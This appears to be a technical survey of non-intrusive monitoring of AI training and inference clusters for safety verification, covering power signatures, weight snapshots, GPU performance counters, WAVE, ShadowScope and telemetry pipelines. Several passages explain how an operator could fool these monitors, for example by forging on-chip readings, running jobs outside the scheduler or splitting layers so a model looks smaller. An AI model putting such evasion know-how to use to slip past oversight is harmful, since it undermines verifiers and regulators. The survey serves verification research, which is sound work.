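# Non-intrusive monitoring of AI training and inference clusters for safety verification

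## What a cluster monitor must show and what makes it intrusive

Companies build the most capable AI models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. The same chips handle both training, which computes and applies changes to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and inference, which runs a finished model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Monitoring a cluster for safety verification means establishing from outside whether it is doing training, inference or neither. The operator runs the cluster, and the verifier, which may be a regulator, a treaty partner or a cloud provider, checks it. Monitoring is non-intrusive to the extent that it does not slow the operator's work or reveal its content.

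Most proposals concentrate on training because it needs far more hardware than inference. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. Existing rules already rely on that difference. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that all of them depend on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical way to check them.

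### How a large cluster is built

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), published by Meta, gives an unusually full description of an AI cluster. The 150-megawatt data centre has 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, spread over five buildings of four halls each. The GPUs sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, and each rack of servers holds 36 GPUs. Cables join two racks into a pod of 72 GPUs that exchange data over very fast short-range links. Each GPU also has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to a back-end network, whose three levels of switches carry GPU traffic between pods, and a 200-gigabit-per-second connection to a front-end network for general use. Other racks hold storage servers and data-processing machines. An uplink connects the site to the outside world.

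Electricity flows from main switchboards of about 3 megawatts each, through smaller switchboards, to panels of up to 197.5 kilowatts, and then to the racks. Power can be measured at each level, but the existing readings serve the operator's purposes. Meta's engineers found that readings from the racks' power supplies consistently overstate consumption. This bias is reasonable for preventing overloads, but the engineers correct it using sensors at the panels.

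The counts in the table come from Meta's layout; those for pods and switchboards are simple arithmetic.

| Place | Number at Meta's site | What an observer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 83,000 | Performance counters (registers that count hardware events such as memory reads) and telemetry (the chip's readings of its own power, temperature and utilization) |
| Accelerator's power cable | At least one per accelerator or board | Electric current, up to millions of times a second |
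| 72-GPU pod | About 1,150 | Power of the pod; traffic that leaves it |
| Main switchboard | 60 | Combined power of some 1,400 GPUs, plus network gear, storage and cooling |
| Site boundary | 1 | Total power; all data that enters or leaves |

A verifier who measures near the bottom of the table needs few devices, but the readings combine many jobs and include a good deal of cooling. Measurements near the top are much more detailed, but the operator has more control over the instrument. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), the main weakness of on-chip readings is that the operator's own software collects them and could forge them. The choice gets harder every year as sites grow. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that training campuses now range from 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, so Meta's 150-megawatt site is small by comparison.

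### One training step, and the traces it leaves

Training repeats one step thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. It begins with a forward pass: the accelerators run a batch of examples through the model, layer by layer, and measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones. In the backward pass they work through the layers in reverse and compute a gradient for every weight, that is, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Since each accelerator has seen only part of the batch, or holds only part of the model, they must then exchange and combine their gradients. Last comes the optimizer update, which writes new values into the weights. In its simplest form:

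new weight = old weight − learning rate × average gradient

Inference uses only the forward pass. The system processes the user's prompt in a short burst that draws a lot of power, then generates the answer piece by piece. It doesn't compute or exchange gradients, and the weights don't change.

The best-known physical trace comes from the exchange of gradients, when every accelerator has to wait for the slowest one. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of rack power supply, describes accelerators alternating between computing and pausing in near lockstep, with the power of an NVIDIA H100 falling by about 80% almost instantly at each pause. When thousands of GPUs do this together, the whole building's power consumption pulses. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites reports from grid monitors that link AI data centres to oscillations near one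 cycle per second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) points out that pauses to save a checkpoint, a stored copy of the run, add similar but slower dips.

Serving a model has no such shared rhythm. Requests join and leave the batch at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing, and nothing makes separate copies of the model pause together. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) therefore model inference as power fluctuations over a broad band of frequencies, with random bursts for incoming prompts. This power model is reasonable given how serving software schedules work, but they chose the size of the fluctuations themselves.

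Memory and network traffic, like power use, can help distinguish training from inference. The memory holding the weights changes after every training step but stays fixed during inference. Gradients also take up far more network capacity than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a physical limit based on this difference in network use. Perhaps 128 chips could communicate freely among themselves, but their outside connection would be capped at a rate that is enough for text but not for gradients.

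These traces are only indirect evidence of training. A power meter detects a repeating pattern, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other loads with a similar cycle will set off their detector. An honest operator may also have good reasons to remove the pulse. Power swings of this size can endanger the grid, and *EasyRider* reports that some new data centres have failed to get permission because of them. Its remedy smooths an abrupt 80% drop at the rack into a gradual change over tens of seconds on the grid side. A meter upstream of such equipment would miss much of the rhythm, even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

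### The verifier's two questions

An operator normally starts by declaring what the cluster is doing, and the verifier then has two things to find out. Is the declared workload real? And is anything undeclared running? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divide these further:

- Declared work must be what the operator claims it is (their subgoal 1.A), and it must also obey the rules (1.B). An operator could honestly declare a training run that uses prohibited data.
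- Known clusters must have no large undeclared uses (2.A), and there must be no hidden clusters (2.B).

Counters, power meters and network taps are relevant to subgoals 1.A and 2.A. They cannot be used to judge whether a model is dangerous, which requires testing the model, or to find an undeclared building, which requires inspections and records of where chips went. Baker and colleagues note that a rational violator will target whichever subgoal offers the best chance of escape. Excellent power meters at every known site therefore add little if chips can disappear on their way from the factory.

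Whether a cluster is training or serving is also a cruder question than 1.A, because a monitor that correctly reports "training" has not shown that the run is the one the operator declared. Baker and colleagues therefore treat workload classification as a supplement to verification, too coarse to meet any of their subgoals alone. For 2.A they prefer compute accounting, which adds up the chip-hours that the declared work needs, compares the total with what the cluster delivered, and checks whether enough remains for a violation. The margin of error has to be small because 5% of the chip-hours at a site like Meta's equals the output of 4,150 GPUs, and Baker and colleagues already count thousands of high-end chips running for several months as large-scale.

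Kimpson and colleagues treat the search for undeclared training as a statistical test. The starting assumption is that the facility is running its declared inference, and the alternative is that it is running training instead. A monitor's detection rate is the share of real training it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work it flags by mistake. A verifier needs to know both rates and how often the monitor checks. With a check every five minutes, or 288 a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day for an honest operator.

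### Shavit's proposal: snapshots of the weights

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) developed in detail the idea of checking compliance with AI rules through the chips themselves. Its scheme collects samples of the model's weights and does not monitor physical traces.

At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip's operations and copies the portion of the weights in its memory to storage that the operator controls. The timing has to be random, or the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The chip also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the weights but would no longer match if anyone altered them. It keeps the hash or sends it, signed, to a server that the verifier trusts. The operator stores a transcript of every training run, made up of the data, the settings and intermediate versions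 of the model. Later, an inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes, checks for tampering and asks for the matching transcripts. A transcript is valid if retraining from it would reproduce the recorded weights.

Repeating every run in full would cost as much as the original training, and operators would not want to hand over their data. Shavit leaves the efficient and confidential check of transcripts as an open problem. The number of chips to inspect is easier to calculate. To catch a run with probability p, the verifier must sample at least

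s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (Tm / T), where q = (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

chips in each monitoring period of Tm days. Here H is the size of the run in operations, a is what one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the operator owns, and f is the number of snapshots per chip per day. The first factor of q is the fraction of the operator's chips that the run must have used. The second is the chance that such a chip took at least one snapshot during the period. Their product is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds the evidence.

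Larger training runs take fewer inspections to detect. Shavit considers an operator with 100,000 chips, each producing one snapshot every ten days, and a target of a 90% chance of detection within 30 days. Detecting a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require about 24,300 inspections a year, while a run about thirty times larger would require 771. He estimates that detecting a run of the larger size among ten million chips worldwide would take around 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

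Shavit also identifies a problem that most later monitoring work tries to solve. Accelerators run climate models and other scientific programs too, and he saw no straightforward way for a chip to determine whether its current job was training and so needed a snapshot. He thought some fraction of the chips would have to stay outside the system until someone found a way.

### Six layers of evidence

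Baker and colleagues include chip-based logging in a scheme of six verification layers. One layer relies on security features inside the accelerators, which could sign statements about the software the chips run (attestation) and keep traces of their activity. Two rely on separate devices. Network taps copy the traffic on a link for inspection, and analog sensors measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies.

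Using several monitoring methods helps because they fail in different ways. Features inside the chip give the clearest view of the computation, but the verifier must then trust the chip it is checking, and replacing millions of insecure chips would be extremely expensive. External devices don't rely on that chip and can be added to existing machines. However, analog sensors require the verifier to infer the computation from outside, with wider error margins, and the strongest network taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chip. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but nobody knows how many people would come forward from a small, carefully chosen team.

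Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own once fully built, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably. Their paper describes the problems but does not test the solutions. Later experiments have begun to provide some evidence. For instance, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents its results as a test of the layer built into the chip.

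### Three ways to intrude

A monitor can intrude by slowing the cluster's work, altering what it measures, or exposing secrets. A method may do well on one of these and badly on another, so it helps to assess them separately.

Slowing the work is the simplest to measure:

slowdown = (monitored time / normal time) − 1

If a training step takes 1.00 seconds normally and 1.03 seconds with monitoring, the slowdown is 3%. Synchronised training magnifies small delays because one late chip holds up the rest, a concern Shavit raised about his own design. At Meta's site, taking one snapshot per chip every ten days would mean 8,300 snapshots a day across 83,000 chips, or about one every ten seconds. If all the chips belonged to a single run and each snapshot stalled it for a tenth of a second (a duration chosen only for illustration), the run would slow by about 1%, equivalent to losing the output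 of 830 chips.

Monitoring also produces data that somebody has to move and store:

data rate = devices × signals × samples per second × bytes per sample

Collecting ten four-byte telemetry signals from each of Meta's 83,000 GPUs once a second produces 3.3 megabytes per second, or about 290 gigabytes a day, which is trivial for such a site. A current probe on every GPU that took ten million two-byte samples a second would produce 1.7 terabytes per second. Power readings from the 60 main switchboards, taken twenty times a second, would produce less than 5 kilobytes per second. A network tap that copies everything produces data at the same rate as the traffic on the link, and NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* gives the capacity between GPUs inside a single rack as 130 terabytes per second. Nobody could store that for long, so taps at this level have to sample or condense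 what they copy. Aggregation, which combines readings before sending them, also cuts the data rate for other monitors but loses detail.

A monitor alters what it measures when its activity changes how the chip behaves. If it freezes one accelerator, the step takes longer for all the others, which also changes the rhythm in the power supply that another instrument may be measuring. The verifier could not easily subtract the disturbance, because real runs are already irregular. Kimpson and colleagues cite cases where overheating chips and congested links cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A clamp around a power cable has no such effect on the computation. Baker and colleagues list this as an advantage of simple sensors, and they would accept one sensor per server rack where wide error margins are tolerable.

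### Assurance and exposure

Exposing secrets is the hardest of the three to quantify, and it may determine whether any agreement is reached. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, illustrates the problem with the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were valuable because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every inspector was also a potential spy. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the talks failed. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

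The essay argues that AI verification faces a self-reinforcing version of the same trade-off. More access gives more assurance but also reveals more secrets, while limiting access leaves doubt that domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more. Monitoring meant only to check the size of a training run might also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. Advances in analysis increase this risk, since the verifier can keep its records and re-examine them later with better tools.

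Baker and colleagues propose a partial solution in which both sides would examine the design of every monitoring device, the operator would physically limit what it can send out, and secured computers would analyze the data and release little more than a verdict on compliance. On paper, this protects weights and training data fairly well, but it does less to hide patterns of activity over time. An hourly report of only "training" or "not training" would produce 8,760 data points a year, from which a rival could reconstruct much of a laboratory's schedule. The essay calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected party should be able to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. It acknowledges that whether this can work against a state is still conjecture.

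The alternatives to discreet monitoring are blunter. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist, and that temporary access to the operator's code would make readings such as power easier to interpret. They also discuss re-running parts of the declared work in a data centre trusted by both sides, which would first have to be built. Barnett sees two further options for states that do not trust their monitors at all. They could give each other full visibility of every workload, which need not slow the chips but would reveal nearly everything an operator wants to protect. Or they could switch off or disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Switching a cluster off would expose almost no secrets, but its owner would lose all the income and services that inference would have provided.

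## Performance counters in accelerators: choosing events and paying to read them

To monitor a cluster without fully accessing or interrupting the operator's workloads, a verifier can start with the performance counters built into accelerators. Chip makers provide these counters to help programmers find out why a program runs slowly, but a verifier can also use them to judge what kind of program is running. The choice of events to count affects what the verifier can learn, while the monitoring overhead depends mostly on how the verifier reads the counters.

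### From event to number

A GPU is largely made of repeated units. The plug-in card version of NVIDIA's H100 has 114 streaming multiprocessors, which are NVIDIA's basic compute units, along with slices of cache (fast on-chip memory) and channels to the main memory. Software gives the GPU work by launching kernels, which are individual programs such as a single matrix multiplication.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a security paper, describes a counter design that closely resembles NVIDIA's own. When an event such as a cache miss happens in a multiprocessor, a wire carries a one-bit signal for that clock cycle. Many of these wires lead to a selector, and the firmware can choose which signal passes through by writing to a register. A 32-bit counter then adds one for every cycle in which the selected signal is on. At the end of each sampling window, the unit freezes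 the counter, copies its value into a buffer with a timestamp, and resets the counter to zero.

A 32-bit counter can count to about 4.3 billion. If a chip runs at two billion cycles a second, an event that occurs in every cycle will fill the counter in just over two seconds, so the monitor has to read it at least every two seconds.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*, traced the steps in taking a measurement on an NVIDIA chip. A closed-source NVIDIA library works out which raw counts the measurement needs, and the driver writes the matching selections into the chip. The kernel runs, the chip copies its counts into the host computer's memory, and the library computes the metric from them. For example, it divides 30 million cache hits by 40 million accesses to get a hit rate of 75%.

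The library also merges counts from the chip's separate units. Wang and colleagues found that the chip returns a count for each unit, but NVIDIA's current profilers report only sums, averages, maxima and minima. These figures can hide uneven workloads. In one test with 64 multiprocessors, 50 stayed busy 1.8 times as long as the other 14. The researchers wrote a decoder that recovers the separate counts, and on NVIDIA's H20 chip its totals exactly matched the official ones for about 73,000 compute and cache metrics. An operator may well prefer the merged figures because they disclose less. A verifier who accepts them relies on a vendor's unpublished code, although decoders like this one make that code easier to check.

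### Choosing among thousands of events

Wang and colleagues catalogued 2,785 raw counts and about 236,000 derived metrics for the H100, but a running kernel can read only eight counter registers at a time. Four cover the kernel's own section of a multiprocessor, and four cover the whole multiprocessor.

Ordinary processors also have far more events than counters. *BayesPerf* (Banerjee, Kalbarczyk and colleagues, 2021) reports that a modern Intel core has three fixed counters and eight programmable ones, while two versions of one Intel design offered 400 and 1,623 programmable events. An extra event needs little more than a wire to the selector, but an extra counter needs its own storage, adder and readout path. According to the paper, manufacturers will probably never add enough counters, because the added complexity is hard to justify in a commercial chip.

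A verifier therefore has to choose a few events that would distinguish training from inference. A chip running a model with 7 billion two-byte weights reads about 14 gigabytes of weights from memory to generate one token, and writes comparatively little. In a training step, the optimizer update also writes at least 14 gigabytes of new weights. Counts of memory reads and writes should therefore separate training from inference fairly well.

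Counting arithmetic operations is less useful, since training and inference both consist mainly of matrix multiplications. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested one popular measure, arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. Of 286 inference and other non-training configurations on an H100, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt, for instance, can have almost the same arithmetic intensity as training.

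Some events also cannot be counted at the same time. Almusaddar and colleagues found that on NVIDIA's older V100, the instruction count produces 80 readings per sample, one for each multiprocessor, while a memory-read event produces only 16, one for each group of five multiprocessors. The software can count events together only if they produce the same number of readings, so a monitor that needs both counts has to alternate between them or run the work again.

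### When events take turns

To share counters over time, a timer interrupts the processor at intervals and the monitoring software switches to the next set of events. Each event goes uncounted for part of the run, so the software scales up what it recorded:

estimated total = recorded count × (length of the run / time spent counting)

Suppose four sets of events take turns using the counters over ten seconds, and memory writes are counted for 2.5 seconds. If the counter records 4 million writes in that time, the estimate for the full ten seconds is 4 million × (10 / 2.5) = 16 million. This estimate is correct if the program wrote to memory at a steady rate.

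But suppose the program wrote 1.6 million times a second during those 2.5 seconds and then slowed to 0.2 million. The other 7.5 seconds would add only 1.5 million writes, so the true total would be 5.5 million and the estimate would be almost three times too high. If the counter had instead been active for 2.5 seconds of the slower phase, it would have recorded 0.5 million writes and the estimate would have been 2 million, far too low.

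Taking many short turns usually reduces the error, but training is so regular that the turns can synchronize with it. If a training step and a full rotation of the events both last one second, the write counter will record only the same quarter of every step and could miss every optimizer update for weeks. Randomizing the order would avoid this.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how large such errors can be. Two runs of a program never match exactly, so there is no true count to compare against. Instead, they compared runs on an Intel processor in which 35 events shared the counters with runs that counted four events at a time without sharing. The average difference was 58%. Some of that must be natural variation between runs, so the error from sharing alone is probably smaller. They point out that counting 35 events is plausible, because a single Intel metric for how well a core is used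 draws on 16 counters, and adding two related metrics brings the total to 29.

Their remedy, BayesPerf, exploits the fact that events constrain one another. In a simple processor, for example:

memory bandwidth = (cache misses × bytes per cache line + direct transfers × bytes per transfer) / clock cycles

Good measurements of most of these terms keep the error in the remaining one small. BayesPerf keeps counting at least one event when it switches from one set of events to the next, which links the two sets statistically. It then estimates the events that have no counter at that moment and gives a range of likely values for each.

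The calculation reduced the average error from 40.1% to 7.6%. Running it in software made each reading about nine times slower, but running it on a separate reprogrammable chip cut the extra delay to under 2%. The work used Intel and IBM processors. A version for GPUs would need equally good knowledge of how a GPU's events relate to each other, and the vendor holds much of that knowledge.

### Running the same kernel again

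Running a kernel several times can give every event a complete count, so no scaling is needed. *KEET* (2026), which uses language models to explain GPU performance, describes how NVIDIA's detailed profiler, Nsight Compute, replays each selected kernel and collects different metrics on each pass. The profiler's fullest setting covers more than 1,200 counters, according to *Optimas* (2026), which uses language models to speed up programs.

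Each pass requires at least one full run of the kernel. If 24 events needed six passes of four events each, the kernel would take at least six times as long, an overhead of at least 500%. The profiler would also need time to restore any memory the previous pass had overwritten. Kernels that exchange gradients between accelerators are harder to replay because the other accelerators would have to repeat their part.

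Profiling also adds a fixed delay to each kernel launch, so short kernels slow down by the largest percentage. *Argus* (2026), a system for combining several kinds of GPU measurement, timed this delay on a kernel that normally takes 38 microseconds. Nsight Systems, a lighter NVIDIA tool that records a timeline of the work, added 1.19 microseconds, or about 3%. Instruction-level profiling through CUPTI, NVIDIA's programming interface for profilers, added between 3.85 and 12.92 milliseconds, so the kernel took roughly 100 to 340 times as long as usual. Argus's own tracing slowed a 22-microsecond kernel by 10.5% but a half-millisecond kernel by only 0.25%.

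Programmers can accept these delays because they profile a program once and then run it normally. *Warpline* (2026), a tool for optimising kernels, takes its hardware measurements in a separate run and aligns them with its main trace afterwards. That is sensible when the user wants both runs to be the same, but a verifier can't assume they are, because the operator decides what runs each time.

### NVIDIA's tools for reading a GPU

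The cheapest option is the NVIDIA Management Library, or NVML, which returns readings that the chip maintains all the time. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* collected nine of these once a second:

- how busy the GPU and its memory were, and how much memory was in use;
- power and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the multiprocessors and the memory;
- traffic in each direction over the link to the host computer.

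The paper uses these metrics to train a classifier that recognises AI training. They require no event selection, and collecting them caused no measurable slowdown. NVIDIA has offered them on every GPU since its Pascal generation of 2016.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's manual gives an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on the old Fermi and Kepler generations, but gives no accuracy figure for the A100's on-chip energy counter. This matters because compute accounting needs a small margin of error.

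NVML can also report some metrics based on performance counters. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, a set of slides by Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), shows the procedure. The software takes one sample, waits while the GPU works, takes a second sample and uses the library to calculate the metrics for the interval between them. The team monitored 52 machines, each with four H100s, once a minute for four weeks while users ran their normal jobs. It calculated power from the energy counter. If a GPU uses 30,000 joules in 60 seconds, its average power is 500 watts. A one-minute average is useful for energy accounting but hides the power pulses of a training step that lasts a second.

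NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) runs as a service beside the workload and publishes its readings at a network address for other programs to collect. NVIDIA's *GPU Telemetry with AIPerf* describes using DCGM for inference servers and NVML's Python interface as a simpler choice for local monitoring. Besides power, temperature, memory and utilization, DCGM can report the activity of the tensor cores (the circuits for matrix multiplication) and traffic over the fast links between GPUs. Link traffic is especially relevant because it includes the exchange of gradients. These additional readings use selectable counters, so the limits on combining events restrict how many can be collected at once.

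Nsight Compute gives far more detail than the other two. It can report one total per kernel or a series of readings at fixed intervals while the kernel runs. *Warpline* collects 19 such series, covering arithmetic, memory traffic, the reasons for delays and the resources in use. But detailed profiling generally has to run close to the operator's code. Almusaddar and colleagues note that CUPTI can only profile kernels in the same context (program session on the GPU) as the profiler, so an outside verifier would need support from the operator's program. They also note that operators often disable software access to the counters because the counts can leak information about other users' work.

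### WAVE: checking the size of a model in service

WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, deliberately uses that leakage to check claims about a model's size during inference without looking at the weights. A cloud customer could use it to confirm that a provider hasn't substituted a smaller model for the one it sells, and a regulator could check that a model stays below a size limit.

The team's code and data, published on GitHub as sept-usc's *Wave*, show how the check works. The GPU runs the model just long enough to process a prompt and generate two tokens, which are short pieces of text. Nsight Compute records the counts for each kernel. WAVE takes the counts from the second token and compares measurements such as bytes loaded with what a model of a given shape should need.

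A simplified calculation shows why this is informative. At each layer, a language model multiplies its current representation of the text by three weight matrices, known as the query, key and value matrices. If that representation consists of d numbers, each matrix in the basic design has d × d weights. At two bytes per weight, the chip must load at least

3 × d² × 2 bytes

for this part of the layer. That is 6.3 megabytes if d is 1,024 and 101 megabytes if d is 4,096. Working backwards, a load of 25 megabytes suggests a d of about 2,048. Counting the layers and examining the other matrices in the same way gives an estimate of the whole model.

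WAVE's software looks for a model that would break the claimed limit and still fit the recorded counts. Finding one is evidence of a violation. The tests used GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on two consumer GPUs and an H100, with limits set 25% above or below the real size, so they give little idea of how WAVE would treat a model that is only 5% too large. Another set of tests covered an operator who tries to make the model appear smaller by dividing large layers into smaller operations. Its 14 cases, 13 of which involve some splitting, all use the same layer dimensions, so the set is a useful first test but too narrow to predict how WAVE would perform against a determined operator.

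*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports that WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy using 24 counters per kernel, at an overhead of 1,200–5,300%. WAVE distinguishes between kinds of inference, so the accuracy is not a detection rate for training. The overhead figure is second-hand and comes from a paper that favours a method with lower overhead. WAVE's online guide gives no percentage, but the team has published timings for all three GPUs, so others can check the figure. Its scripts measure the delay once with a single timing metric and once with the full set, which should help to show how much of the overhead comes from the profiler itself. Large overheads are plausible given what *Argus* measured for a single short kernel.

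At the reported rates, a job would take 13 to 54 times as long as normal. Nobody could profile a whole service that way, but occasional checks might be affordable:

average slowdown = share of work profiled × overhead

To keep the average slowdown to 1%, the verifier could profile one request in 1,200 at the lower overhead, or one in 5,300 at the higher. This is feasible for inference because requests run separately, but in synchronised training one profiled accelerator would hold up all the others during the check. Profiling would also slow the work enough to alert the operator, who could then make sure that the work was compliant until the check ended. Although WAVE never reads the weights, the counts reveal the model's dimensions, which many companies treat as confidential.

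### ShadowScope: comparing a kernel with its reference

ShadowScope, a security system by Almusaddar and colleagues, uses counters to check whether a known program is running as it should. It records reference readings for each trusted kernel under safe conditions, then compares later readings with them to look for signs of an attack. A verifier could in principle use the same approach to test whether an operator is running its declared workload.

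ShadowScope checks each kernel in a program separately, because GPU timing shifts from run to run and would make a single reference for the whole program fragile. It places a tiny marker program before and after each kernel. The marker performs a rare type of memory operation that shows up clearly in one of the counters, so the software can find the kernel's boundaries. For each kernel, the software slides the new trace along the reference to find the best match and accepts a correlation above 0.8. It raises an alarm only after four mismatches in a row.

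The researchers tested four types of attack on a V100 and a consumer RTX 4060, with 100 normal and 100 attacked runs of each program. They counted only four events at a time. To detect hijacked or skipped kernels, they used instructions, memory loads, memory stores and the marker's operation, but for attacks on memory they switched to cache and main-memory events.

| Attack | Attacks detected, on average | Normal runs wrongly flagged, on average |
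|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a kernel to malicious code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Corrupting memory by rapid repeated access | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs through memory | 100% | 4% |

Detection was worse than average for some programs. For one sorting program, the system detected 87% of the redirected kernels and wrongly flagged 25% of the normal runs. The researchers attribute this to slow sampling, which yielded fewer than 20 readings for some of the fastest kernels. Running a second program on the same GPU also distorted the traces, lowering the similarity between an image-recognition network's traces and its normal ones from 0.98 to 0.90. Inference servers constantly mix requests of different lengths, so stable reference traces would probably be harder to obtain there than in these tests.

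ShadowScope also assumes an outside attacker without special privileges, trustworthy counters, and a program owner who willingly adds the markers. In safety verification, however, the owner is the party under suspicion and could attach the expected markers to different work. The verifier would therefore have to rely on the traces themselves and protect the counters from interference.

ShadowScope+ is a hardware version designed to avoid the slow sampling and the overhead of profiling. Each multiprocessor sends its counts to a checking unit on the chip, which adds them up, compares the totals with the reference and can stop the kernel if they differ too much. The data need not leave the GPU, which helps with both confidentiality and speed. The reported average slowdown is 4.6%, far below the figures for Nsight Compute, but Meta's site would still lose the output of about 3,700 GPUs. ShadowScope+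 would also require a change to the chip, so a verifier could not add it to accelerators that operators already own.

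## Collecting counter readings across a running cluster

To work out what a whole cluster is doing, a verifier needs readings from every accelerator, taken at known times, and a way to tell which job each one was running. Operators already gather such data to find faulty machines and wasted capacity. A verifier could probably adapt these operators' systems, and published accounts of them give some idea of the resources required.

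### From the chip to the database

Supercomputer centres settled on the basic design more than a decade ago. *The Lightweight Distributed Metric Service* (2014) introduced a system of the same name, LDMS for short, which large American sites have continued to use. A reading passes through four stages:

1. On each server, a small program called a sampler reads the counters at fixed intervals and writes the values into a block of memory. Each new set overwrites the last, so the sampler keeps no history.
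2. An aggregator, which usually runs on a machine outside the workload, copies these blocks from many servers.
3. The aggregator passes the values on to a database.
4. An analyst matches them with the records of the job scheduler, the software that assigns servers to users.

*Large Scale System Monitoring and Analysis on Blue Waters using OVIS*, by Showerman, Enos and colleagues, describes how LDMS ran on Blue Waters, an American supercomputer with 27,648 servers. Each server supplied 194 readings of eight bytes, or 1,552 bytes per sample. Across the machine, that comes to 62 gigabytes a day at one sample a minute, or 3.7 terabytes at one a second. Four aggregators covered the machine, and each could take over another's servers if the other failed. The aggregators used remote direct memory access, in which the network hardware copies data out of a server's memory without involving its processor.

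Newer installations have longer pipelines. *Evaluating and Influencing Extreme-Scale Monitoring Implementations* (Barry, Brandt and colleagues) describes the pipeline on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. Perlmutter's aggregators publish every reading as a separate text message to Kafka, a system for distributing streams of data, and other software copies the messages into a central database. One example message uses more than 400 characters to deliver a single number. The full machine produces between 100,000 and a million messages a second. The vendor's forwarding tool could not keep up and stopped at random times, so the centre had to find another way to forward the messages.

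LDMS discards a reading if the aggregator fetches it halfway through an update, so even honest clusters have gaps in their records. A verifier would have to decide in advance how much missing data to accept.

The last stage, matching readings to jobs, is simple in principle. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) started with Perlmutter readings labelled with a time, server and GPU but no job number. The scheduler's records listed each job's servers and its start and end times, so the researchers assigned every reading from those servers in that period to the job. They discarded readings that matched no job, which makes sense in a study of users' habits. A verifier would want to examine those readings first, because an operator could run undeclared work outside the scheduler.

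Even detailed counter readings are much less useful without good scheduler records. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) monitored a university cluster for several months but obtained exact records of which job had which GPU only for the final ten days, so they limited their analysis to those days to avoid guessing.

### Collecting through the server or around it

The LDMS samplers run on the server's main processor, next to the operator's job, which is called in-band collection. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware and usually has its own network connection. Collecting readings through this controller is called out-of-band collection, and Redfish is a standard interface for it. Perlmutter uses both methods and sends the results to the same Kafka system.

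Out-of-band collection takes no time from the main processor and continues if the server's operating system crashes. But a management controller mostly reports power, temperature and faults, and gives little information about what the GPUs are computing. For example, the Chinese company Tencent was using its tracing system, *Argus*, to monitor a training job on about 10,000 GPUs when the training step slowed from 30 seconds to more than 90. Out-of-band monitoring reported a failed network port on one of the affected servers, so the operations team scheduled a network repair. But the in-band timings showed that eight GPUs were slow at pure arithmetic, which involves no network traffic. Replacing the servers restored the normal speed.

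A verifier relying on the management controllers would have seen only the misleading alarm. The operator also administers these controllers, so moving collection there does not by itself make the readings trustworthy.

### What LDMS cost on Blue Waters

Each LDMS sample occupied a server for about 400 microseconds. Showerman and colleagues looked for the effect with a program that repeats a 100-microsecond loop and records any delay. Sampling once a second added 50 to 60 late loops among 16 million, each late by 375 to 475 microseconds, as one would expect. They also reported no significant effect from sampling once a minute, but that test ended before LDMS took a sample.

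Tests with real applications were less sensitive. A physics simulation on 2,744 servers averaged 11.151 seconds per step without monitoring and 11.179 seconds with one-second sampling. This 0.25% difference is far smaller than the normal variation between steps. A second program, on 8,192 servers, ran faster with monitoring, taking 90 to 92 seconds in three monitored runs and 92 to 99 seconds in three unmonitored runs.

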